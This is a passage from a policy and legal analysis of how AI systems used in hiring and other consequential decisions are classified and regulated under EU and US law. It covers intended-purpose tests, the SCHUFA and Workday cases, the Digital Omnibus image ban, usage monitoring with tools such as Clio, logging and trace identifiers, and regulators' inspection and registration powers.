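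Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* adds that the possibility of later printing did not affect how the CJEU classified the wristbands at the time of supply. By analogy, an employer's decision to connect a parser to its assistant would not change how the vendor's product is classified. Vendors can therefore classify a product with a good deal of certainty before the first sale. But EU medical-device law covers little that the AI Act's purpose test would miss, apart from products whose functions contradict their documents.

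### What American regulators can infer from known use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider much more than a product's stated purpose. Under the federal device rule, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The eCFR's current text, *Meaning of intended uses*, lists evidence that may show this intent, including the company's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances include customers using the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

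A manufacturer's knowledge is a sensitive subject because manufacturers often know about off-label use, in which doctors use an approved product for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Until 2021, the rule required a manufacturer that knew of such use to supply adequate labelling for it. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* observes that this seemed to make companies responsible for off-label use merely because they knew about it.

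After six years of proposals and delays, the FDA removed that sentence in August 2021. Under the new version, a company is not considered to intend an unapproved use of an approved device "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use the device that way. According to Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), the FDA can still consider that knowledge together with other evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, reads the FDA's comments to mean that sales data showing off-label demand would not be enough alone either.

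The proviso protects only products that companies may already sell for at least one medical use. The FDA has more discretion over products that have no medical authorisation, and several of the cases it cites in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) involve companies that denied any medical purpose. In a 1992 case, a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves said it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the company stored them with a type of cornstarch used only for medical gloves. The court found "overwhelming evidence" that they were medical devices. In other cases, sellers labelled synthetic drugs "not for human consumption" although they knew customers consumed them.

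Some companies wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The FDA replied that manufacturers could then avoid regulation by making no claims or false ones. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines addresses the same concern.

An office assistant that has never gone through a high-risk assessment resembles the gloves more than an approved device, because nobody has checked it for any related use. But the glove manufacturer had one customer with one use, while the assistant's vendor might have 10,000 customers and know that 400 of them use it to rank job applicants. The vendor may not have sought that use. A regulator following the American approach could reasonably look for signs that the vendor acted on that knowledge.

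| What the regulator finds | What it could infer about the vendor |
|---|---|
| Support requests from recruiters who rank applicants | It knows of the use, which is weak evidence of intent |
| A warning to those recruiters that rankings may be biased | Nothing more |
| A new template for scoring CVs | It designed part of the product for hiring |
| A sales team that mainly approaches recruitment agencies | It probably intends the use, even if no brochure mentions hiring |
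| A ban on hiring in the terms, alongside the template and sales team | The ban does not reflect its real intention |

If a company gives doctors extra safety information to protect patients who receive a drug off-label, the FDA does not consider this relevant to the company's intent. AI regulators would do well to copy that rule. Otherwise, a vendor that discovers recruiters using its assistant would have a reason not to warn them.

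When the FDA reviews software before sale, it may not examine a function that the company has included but locked. The company must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. Similarly, the vendor of an AI assistant could build a ranking feature and leave it disabled until the vendor had completed the high-risk assessment.

This approach is more powerful than the European version because it covers vendors whose conduct contradicts their documents. But a company cannot easily predict which email, design choice or customer will count against it. Businesses complained to the FDA that the rule was unconstitutionally vague and could discourage products with several uses. The FDA answered that courts had repeatedly rejected the vagueness argument and that manufacturers had shown little difficulty with the rule since 1952. Manufacturers with specialised lawyers and decades of guidance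 may have had little difficulty, but AI vendors lack comparable guidance and case law.

Evidence from customers is also available only after sales begin. The glove case, for example, depended on who had bought the product. The FDA rejected a suggestion that it rely on post-sale measures, because Congress had introduced approval before sale to prevent harm that later enforcement could not undo. For an assistant, evidence of known use would likewise show only after sale that the vendor should have assessed its product.

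### When a credit score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to other businesses. *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

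Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its credit scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough to fall under Article 22, but it was less clear whether a score counted as a decision.

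The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not, because it lacked the information. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal.

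Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores. It also notes that the CJEU treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make a decision covered by the article only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

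A recital of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the assistant names five, and the recruiter interviews those five without opening the other applications. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the list is probably an automated decision about the other 195 applicants, however carefully the recruiter interviews the five.

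This result doesn't depend on what the vendor wrote, or on whether anyone at the employer realised that three employees had assembled a hiring pipeline. The test covers the cases where a hiring purpose is hardest to attribute to anyone. It also applies now, a year before the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems apply.

The ruling does less to make software vendors responsible. The GDPR places the duties in Article 22 on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the hiring example, the controller is normally the employer, and the vendor processes the data on the employer's instructions. A recruitment agency that scores candidates and sells the scores to employers is much closer to SCHUFA's position.

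The word "strongly" leaves a lot of room for argument. An employer that follows the assistant's list for 49 of 50 vacancies clearly draws strongly on it, but one that follows it for 30 might not. Two recruiters in the same office could also use the same software differently, so that only one makes automated decisions. Human review therefore matters much more under the GDPR than under the AI Act's purpose test.

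A provider can't apply such a test before release, because customers have not yet begun to rely on its product. An employer can do slightly better by deciding beforehand how recruiters should use the list and then checking whether they do. But Article 22 does not require a conformity assessment, which might have revealed biased rankings before any applicant lost an interview.

### Colorado, California and Workday

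Several American rules also depend on a system's role in a decision. Colorado's AI statute of 2024, as first enacted, made a system high-risk if, once deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. These decisions included access to jobs, loans, housing and health care. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A list of five recommended applicants would easily qualify, regardless of how the assistant was marketed. The threshold was lower than in the SCHUFA case, because an output only had to be capable of making a difference.

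For software developers, however, the original statute based the duty of care on purpose, covering discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". An employer's duties would therefore have depended on how it used the assistant, while the vendor's would still have depended largely on what it had sold. Colorado's legislators later postponed the statute from February to June 2026 and reconsidered its content, so the 2024 wording illustrates this type of test but may not describe current duties.

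California's privacy agency set a higher threshold in regulations it completed in September 2025. The regulations gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, which apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside these rules, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads all 200 applications and treats the assistant's list as one opinion would probably meet these conditions, but one who only forwards the five names would not.

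Separate California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only *facilitate* a human decision. An employer could fall outside the privacy agency's rules but still be liable for discrimination under the employment rules. This is workable because the two sets of rules have different aims, but whether a system is covered depends heavily on the verb regulators choose.

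Vendors may also face claims in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let Mobley argue that it had acted as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

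Under the agent theory, liability depends on the job an employer delegates, so a vendor could not escape it by calling its product an administrative tool. The theory fits Workday better than the vendor of a general assistant, which may never have agreed to screen applicants. If that vendor's terms banned using the assistant for hiring, an applicant would struggle to show that the vendor had accepted the task. The theory also takes a long time to test in court. Mobley sued in February 2023 and waited 17 months for the ruling that let the agent claim go ahead, and a vendor developing a product during that time could not have known whether the theory would succeed.

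### Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards

The newest test is in the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it releases a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban, regardless of purpose, if

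- the system's design, training, capabilities or interface make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome",
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second alternative covers a general image generator even if its provider never mentions nudity. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can therefore determine whether the provider may release the system, whereas for high-risk systems it matters mainly after classification.

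The ban allows a system to have the technical ability to create images, but the provider has to control that ability, for example by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output or detecting abusive users. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A clause in the terms of service is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website may also need to monitor misuse and give people a way to report it.

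The legislators chose a test of actual use for deployers. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for a furniture catalogue does not break the ban, nor does someone who produces a prohibited image by accident. This division is sensible because the provider controls the safeguards, while the deployer controls the request.

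A provider can apply much of the test before release by trying to generate the prohibited material. Suppose testers send the same 200 ordinary requests to two image generators. If one produces prohibited images 60 times, the outcome is clearly reproducible. If the other does so once, the answer is uncertain, since the Omnibus sets no minimum rate. The state of the art will also change, so a filter adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. Providers of open-source systems can't update copies that other people have downloaded. The recital takes the method of release into account when it comes to correcting misuse, but doesn't specify how much less these providers may do. The ban has applied for only a few days, so there are no court rulings yet.

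If the same test decided which office assistants were high-risk, it would cover many that classification by stated purpose would miss. Ranking applicants is foreseeable and reproducible, since anyone can upload a folder of CVs and ask for the best five. A vendor could keep its assistant out of the high-risk category only with safeguards that worked. It would not help to leave hiring out of the stated purpose, or to ban that use without enforcing the ban.

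But effective safeguards would be much harder to build for hiring. Software can examine an image for nudity, but a list of five names might be a job shortlist, a quiz team or the speakers at a conference. A ranking of applicants is also not harmful in itself, and may be fairer than the recruiter's own, so the test would make sense only for deciding which systems need checking.

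## What can providers and integrators see of how their systems are used?

A legal test that depends on a system's role in a decision only works if someone can observe that role. In the hiring example, the model maker processes the text that goes into and out of its model, the assistant's vendor sees which tools the assistant calls, and the employer knows who got an interview. They would have to combine their records to follow an application from the inbox to the decision. The AI Act requires logging and monitoring only for systems that are already high-risk.

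### Who sees what in the hiring example

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Each request to the model, including any CV text, and the reply | Which requests belong to the same job, and what the recruiter did with the reply |
| Assistant vendor | The recruiter's question, the calls to the mailbox and the parser, and the list of names | Whether the recruiter followed the list |
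| Parser vendor | The CVs, if the parser runs on its servers | The ranking |
| Employer | The applications, the list, the interviews and the person it hired | How the model arrived at the list, and what staff do in private accounts |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what a model maker can see of how its model is used. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by agents that reached the model through its public API, which other companies' software uses. Anthropic could not reliably link requests into sessions, so it analysed each call in isolation. It could not tell whether anyone executed the trades that Claude ordered, or whether a person later reviewed the output. However, it can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, because it supplies both the model and the product.

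A model maker that receives five CVs and a request to compare them is similarly unsure whether a recruiter will interview whoever ranks first or a developer is testing the software with invented applicants. Anthropic suspected that many of the riskiest-looking actions in its sample were tests.

The employer knows the outcome but may not know that AI contributed to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) reports that people brought ChatGPT from their personal lives into their jobs. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a private account, the employer's logs don't record it.

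Company accounts can have the opposite problem, which is too much output to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few employers use agents as heavily as Anthropic does, but any employer can have complete logs without knowing what is in them.

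### What contracts and open models hide

Under a zero-retention contract, the model maker processes a customer's prompts but does not store them. It may still be able to filter requests as they arrive, but it can't later count how many were for hiring.

When a customer self-hosts software, running it on its own servers, the vendor learns only what the software reports back, which may be no more than a version number. Makers of open-weight models see even less. Anyone can download such a model, and its maker can't tell how many copies are running or what they do. If an employer downloads one to rank applicants, only the employer has a record of that use.

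All three arrangements hide a system's use from suppliers, but not necessarily from the employer. An employer that hosts its own assistant may have better logs than one that rents access through a website. The effect on research is more serious, because organisations with sensitive work have the best reasons to choose these arrangements, and those that do will be missing from model makers' usage data.

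### How Clio analyses conversations

A large provider can't have its staff read millions of conversations a day, and its customers would object if it did. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. **Extracting features.** Clio records several attributes of each conversation. Software counts some of them, such as the number of messages, and a model writes others, such as a short description of the task. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so a recruiter's chat might become "compare candidates for a warehouse job".
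2. **Clustering.** Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together.
3. **Summarising.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio places thousands of small groups within broader ones.
5. **Exploring.** Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a tree, without opening the conversations.

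Clio also discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, analyzing 10 million would cost about $4,900, which a large provider could easily afford.

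The minimum group size is a bigger obstacle to finding consequential uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations includes 100 in which recruiters rank applicants. With that minimum, analysts would see a single group of all 100, but they would see none of the groups if Clio split the conversations by occupation into ten groups of ten. Clio might also put the conversations in a larger group called "help with recruitment", in which nobody could pick out the rankings.

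Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, however serious, and does not show what people do after their conversations. But for safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic has used this version to find and ban networks of automated accounts. A provider that chose to enforce a ban on hiring uses could use the same technique to look for customers who break it.

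### What the usage studies show

The newest Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, June 2026) sorts conversations by what they produce. Of work-related conversations, 20% produced documents or reports, 9% explanations, 7% draft emails, and 6% analyses or summaries. These categories don't show whether the output affected anyone's job or loan, or who made the decision. For example, a rejection letter would count as a draft email whether the recruiter or Claude chose whom to reject.

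The report contains little about hiring or lending. Job-application activity falls at weekends, but this category seems to describe people looking for work rather than employers choosing among applicants. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Most of these users were probably dealing with their own taxes.

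The best evidence on operations work is Anthropic's analysis of tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and finance, sales and customer service for no more than a few per cent each. Claude rated the risk of groups of similar calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Agents that monitored the health of computer systems scored 1.1, and those that responded to fire emergencies or gave fire-safety information scored 3.6. The labels don't show whether the monitored system was a hobby website or a pumping station, or whether any of the fires were real.

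An earlier edition of the Index, published in January (Anthropic, 2026), measured the skills of users and the AI, task complexity, Claude's autonomy and success, and whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes. These measures are useful to economists, but none records a decision about a person.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which outside researchers studied usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A Stanford laboratory analysed roughly 250,000 conversations and found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of them, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. The researchers counted work as consequential if it affects others or is hard to undo. That covers much more than influencing a decision about someone's job or credit, and would include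 a letter to one's own landlord.

The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation gives no basis for it. Researchers can't read the conversations, so they may not notice. A question such as "Which decision about a person does this conversation influence?" would therefore lead Claude to report far too many decisions unless it could answer "none".

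OpenAI's published data have similar limits. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, sorts ChatGPT messages by topic, by type of work activity, and by whether the user is asking for information, having ChatGPT do something, or expressing views or feelings. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as outside it. OpenAI (2026) lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in early 2026. Information retrieval could cover both looking up a train time and finding every applicant with a nursing degree.

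Both companies also leave out many of the customers who matter most here. OpenAI includes only accounts that individuals generally manage, and says its data probably under-represent business use. The pilot with outside researchers excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers. An employer that buys an assistant for its personnel department would normally be in one of the excluded groups.

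Better data from business customers would help, but labels would still not show what decisions people make using the output. For example, whether summarizing CVs is a consequential use depends on whether the recruiter also reads the CVs and whom the recruiter then rejects, and the conversation doesn't normally include either fact.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A provider could train a classifier to flag consequential hiring uses. Suppose the provider runs it on 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are such uses. The classifier flags 90% of those (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations (its false-positive rate).

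| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential hiring uses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All other conversations | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags, about 8%, are correct. There are 999 other conversations for every consequential hiring use, so even the classifier's small error rate produces many false alarms. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flag, checking them all would take 3,630 hours, about two years of full-time work.

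Real classifiers may do worse on this task, because job seekers write about the same things as recruiters. Either might paste in a CV and a job advertisement and ask, "How good is the match?" Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for advice on CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information.

Reducing the false-positive rate helps most. At 0.1%, the classifier would produce 18,990 flags, and 47% of them would be correct. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would find the remaining 1,000 uses but barely change the share of correct flags.

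The provider could also search a smaller set of conversations, such as those in which the assistant opened an applicant database. Suppose there are 50,000 of these among the 10 million, and they include 5,000 of the consequential uses. The same classifier would produce 4,950 flags, and 91% would be right. But the other 45,000 conversations probably also concern recruitment, so they would be harder to distinguish from the consequential uses. If the false-positive rate rose to 10%, only half the flags would be right. The provider would also miss every recruiter who uploads CVs by hand.

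A classifier that is often wrong about individual conversations can still help to estimate a total. A provider that knows both error rates exactly can calculate from the 108,900 flags that there are 10,000 consequential uses. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 1.05% and the provider assumes 1%, it will estimate about 15,600 uses, 56% too many.

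### Tracing a decision through a pipeline

Logs of what software did are often more informative than the text of a conversation. A tool-call log records which tool an agent used, when, with what input and what result. In the hiring example, the assistant's log might show that it opened the mailbox at 9:00, sent 200 CVs to the parser at 9:01 and drafted five invitations at 9:04.

The parser's vendor has a separate log, which records that 200 documents arrived but not why. A shared trace identifier connects the two logs. When the recruiter asks for a list, the assistant creates this identifier, a random code, and attaches it to every call it makes. Each tool records the code and passes it on. Someone who collects all the entries with that code can put the steps in order, even if the entries come from several companies.

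*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends logging each agent's actions, messages to other agents and intermediate outputs so that investigators can reconstruct the events that led to a failure. Intermediate outputs matter in hiring because the final list does not show that the parser left a foreign degree blank.

A trace identifier shows which steps belong together, and an agent identifier shows which agent took them. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed attaching agent identifiers to agents' requests to tools and services, which could help reveal significant actions, such as the transfer of sensitive information. They also suggested that summary statistics could show governments how much agents operate in high-risk settings. With these identifiers, the operator of an applicant database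 could count how many entries came from agents rather than people.

An identifier that names only the product cannot distinguish between 40 copies of the same assistant in one company. Chan and colleagues therefore propose identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They consider identifiers most warranted for systems that can have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

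An assistant normally gets a token, a kind of digital pass, for each service it may use on someone's behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that OAuth tokens, a common type, can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the assistant hands the ranking to a sub-agent, the database may record the result without any link to the recruiter's question. Agent identifiers have weaknesses too, since attackers can steal them or use them to target particular agents and users.

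An identifier also doesn't show why an agent acted. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching extra information to it in an "agent card". If the card included the intended purpose, an applicant database could block an assistant whose vendor had ruled out use in hiring, or at least warn the employer. This would be an easy way to enforce a restriction that otherwise exists only in the vendor's documents.

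Tracing fails when people copy information between systems by hand. If an employee pastes the parser's table into the assistant each morning, the assistant starts a new trace with no connection to the parser. Tracing also depends on every supplier, because if one tool drops the code, later steps can't be linked to earlier ones.

### Which signals mark a consequential use?

Actions that change a record or reach a person are usually better evidence of how a system is used than actions that only read data. An assistant that opens applicants' files may be looking for missing forms, but one that writes "rejected" in an applicant database is at least recording a decision.

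| Signal | Who can usually see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sets applicants' status to "rejected" | Assistant vendor, database vendor, employer | A recruiter made the decision and the assistant entered it |
| It reads 200 applications and invites five people | Assistant vendor, employer | A recruiter supplied the five names |
| The same scoring prompt runs for every vacancy | Assistant vendor, employer | Staff are testing the prompt |
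| Interviews nearly always go to the people on its list | Employer | Recruiters read every application and agree |
| It writes a risk label into a loan file | Assistant vendor, lender | The file is a training exercise |
| It sends a command to a pump | Assistant vendor, water company | The pump is part of a simulator |

The innocent explanations are easier to rule out when the log also records what people did. If the assistant ranks 200 applicants at 9:03 and rejects 195 at 9:04, and nobody has opened an application, the assistant has in effect made the decision. If a recruiter opened all 200 files over the previous two days, the assistant may only be entering the recruiter's decisions. An employer that wants to show its staff review applications properly therefore has good reason to log their work too.

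Watching for such actions also greatly reduces the amount of material to review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But reversibility is a poor guide to how much an action matters in hiring, because an employer can easily change "rejected" back to "shortlisted" but has no reason to do so if nobody looks at the application again.

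### Logging and monitoring duties

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't specify whether the provider of a CV ranker must log each ranking or use trace identifiers.

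Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, a short period for a system whose use changes gradually. In the year-long hiring example, an employer that deleted its logs after six months would have no record in December of how the summaries changed after the update in May.

As a deployer, the employer must monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. Article 72 gives the provider the broader duty of post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, from deployers or other sources, to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to look for pipelines that include its product.

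Providers must set out this monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a common template. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council removed that power so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. That is late for software developers, who need to decide what to log while building a product. The guidance would be most useful if it specified a few events that every hiring system should record, such as each ranking, change to an applicant's status and human review.

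These duties do little to reveal undeclared uses, because they apply only after a system has become high-risk. If the assistant's vendor has validly excluded hiring, neither article requires it to check whether customers respect the exclusion. The vendor also has a commercial reason not to check, since it might have to close profitable accounts if it found violations.

An employer that becomes the provider by giving the assistant a hiring purpose must meet both articles. But the assistant may never have logged what Article 12 requires, and nobody can recreate missing logs later. The employer would need the vendor to add logging or share existing records, perhaps through a written agreement under Article 25(4). The Omnibus strengthened the employer's position by adding breaches of that paragraph to the infringements that can lead to fines.

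### Privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a hiring decision contains information about every applicant. It also records which recruiter opened which file and for how long, so recruiters may reasonably worry that their employer will use it to monitor them.

One partial solution is to log a hash instead of the original data. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends hashing important inputs so that investigators can reconstruct the context of a decision without storing sensitive data in the logs. If an applicant complains, the employer can hash the stored CV and compare the result with the log to show that the assistant read that version. But this works only while the employer still has the CV. Hashes also don't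 help detect hiring uses, because nobody can tell from a hash alone whether the file was a CV.

*CLIOPATRA* showed that attackers can extract private information from usage summaries like Clio's. For its pilot, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the summaries it planned to publish. Anthropic reports that they identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but make rare consequential uses harder to find.

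Usage records can also expose companies' secrets. An employer's saved prompts show how it selects staff, and an assistant's tool-call logs show much about its design. Anthropic considers it a harm if someone can link published usage data to a recognisable company's confidential activity, such as an unannounced product.

These objections are strongest against a model maker centrally collecting conversations, because it would keep and search the CVs of people who have never heard of it. They are much weaker against logs kept by the employer, which already holds the applications and is responsible for the decisions. Each company could keep its own records and share only the trace identifiers, so an investigator could request the matching entries after a complaint. This would protect most secrets, but it works only if all the companies keep their logs long enough.

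A vendor can also learn a lot without reading any content. It could count the customers that let the assistant write to an applicant database, and ask them what they use it for. If the count were high, the vendor would know that its ban on hiring uses needs attention, although the count would not include customers whose recruiters type the assistant's five names into the database themselves.

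## How can regulators and outsiders find uses that nobody declared?

The AI Act's registers and reports do little to help an authority find undeclared hiring uses, because they contain only what companies have already recognised as falling under Annex III. The authority's inspection powers would probably let it reconstruct most of what happened at the employer in the hiring example, but finding a reason to inspect is harder. New York City has relied on employers to declare certain hiring tools since 2023, and researchers who checked 391 employers found very few declarations. Outsiders can look for undeclared uses without the employer's help, for instance by sending test applications.

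### Evaluating a suspected misclassification

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly classified the system as not high-risk. If the authority concludes the system is high-risk, it sets the provider a deadline for meeting the requirements. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, and the authority can take provisional measures if the provider does not.

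The European Commission's *Article 80* page refers to systems classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", the filter. This clearly covers a vendor that used the filter to exempt its CV parser. The assistant's vendor never used the filter because it considers its product outside Annex III. On a literal reading, Article 80 therefore does not apply to that vendor.

An authority also has general powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law, to demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises without notice and buy products under a cover identity. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, including employers. For example, an inspector could subscribe to the assistant under an assumed name, upload 20 invented CVs and ask for the best five. This would show whether the assistant will rank applicants, but not whether any employer uses it to do so.

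Article 80 provides for fines if a provider misses the deadline or has misclassified its system *in order to* avoid the requirements. To prove that motive, an inspector needs evidence such as an internal email about keeping the word "recruitment" out of the manual. Under Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, a company that breaches a provider's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, and the European Parliament and Council extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies in the Omnibus. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small mid-cap with €100 million up to €3 million.

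Article 80 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 80* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the legislators postponed the classification rules for Annex III systems to December 2027. Until then, an authority cannot use Article 80 in practice because it has no high-risk category for a hiring assistant.

### Which authority is competent?

The AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group also made its general-purpose model, but the Omnibus leaves four kinds of such system to national authorities:

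- AI related to products under the safety laws in Annex I
- safety components in critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

Deployers come under the AI Office only if they are also the provider or belong to its group.

| Situation | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
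|---|---|---|
| The assistant's vendor licenses another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The vendor also makes the model | AI Office | National authority |
| The same vendor sells a safety component to a waterworks | National authority | National authority |
| The vendor uses its own assistant to hire its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |

In the second row, no single authority supervises both the employer and the vendor. A national inspector who suspects the vendor must send the AI Office a reasoned request setting out the relevant facts and the rules the vendor may have broken. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. It can order a company to explain its system and retain data, and it can inspect the company's premises. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate.

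The order to retain data could matter most for an undeclared use, because a vendor may routinely delete the logs that would prove it. The AI Office can use its powers before it formally opens an investigation.

### What companies have to report

The European Commission's *Article 49* page sets out who must register in the EU database. Providers register their high-risk Annex III systems before release, and any Annex III systems they have exempted through the filter. Public authorities register their own use of high-risk systems, but private employers do not. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

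Under the amended list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the entry for an exempted system contains the provider's contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the filter condition, and whether the system is still on sale. The earlier version, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where the provider sold the system, but the legislators deleted both requirements in the Omnibus.

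The European Commission had wanted to abolish the registration requirement for exempted systems. The EU's data protection bodies replied that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, noted that Parliament and the Council both restored the requirement. The resulting compromise makes the database less useful for finding errors. An inspector can read that a CV parser performs "a narrow procedural task", but has to request the provider's assessment to learn why. The Commission expects that assessment to explain, among other things, why the system does not profile anyone.

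The registration database lists only what providers have declared. An inspector could still find unregistered dedicated hiring products by comparing the database with the exhibitors at a recruitment trade fair. This would not work for the office assistant, whose vendor had no duty to register it, or for a pipeline that exists only inside one company.

Serious-incident reports are similarly limited, because someone has to notice a pattern, connect it to the system and know that the system is high-risk. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after they, or where applicable the deployer, become aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against applicants can qualify. But a recruiter who sees five reasonable names on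 a list has no reason to suspect an incident.

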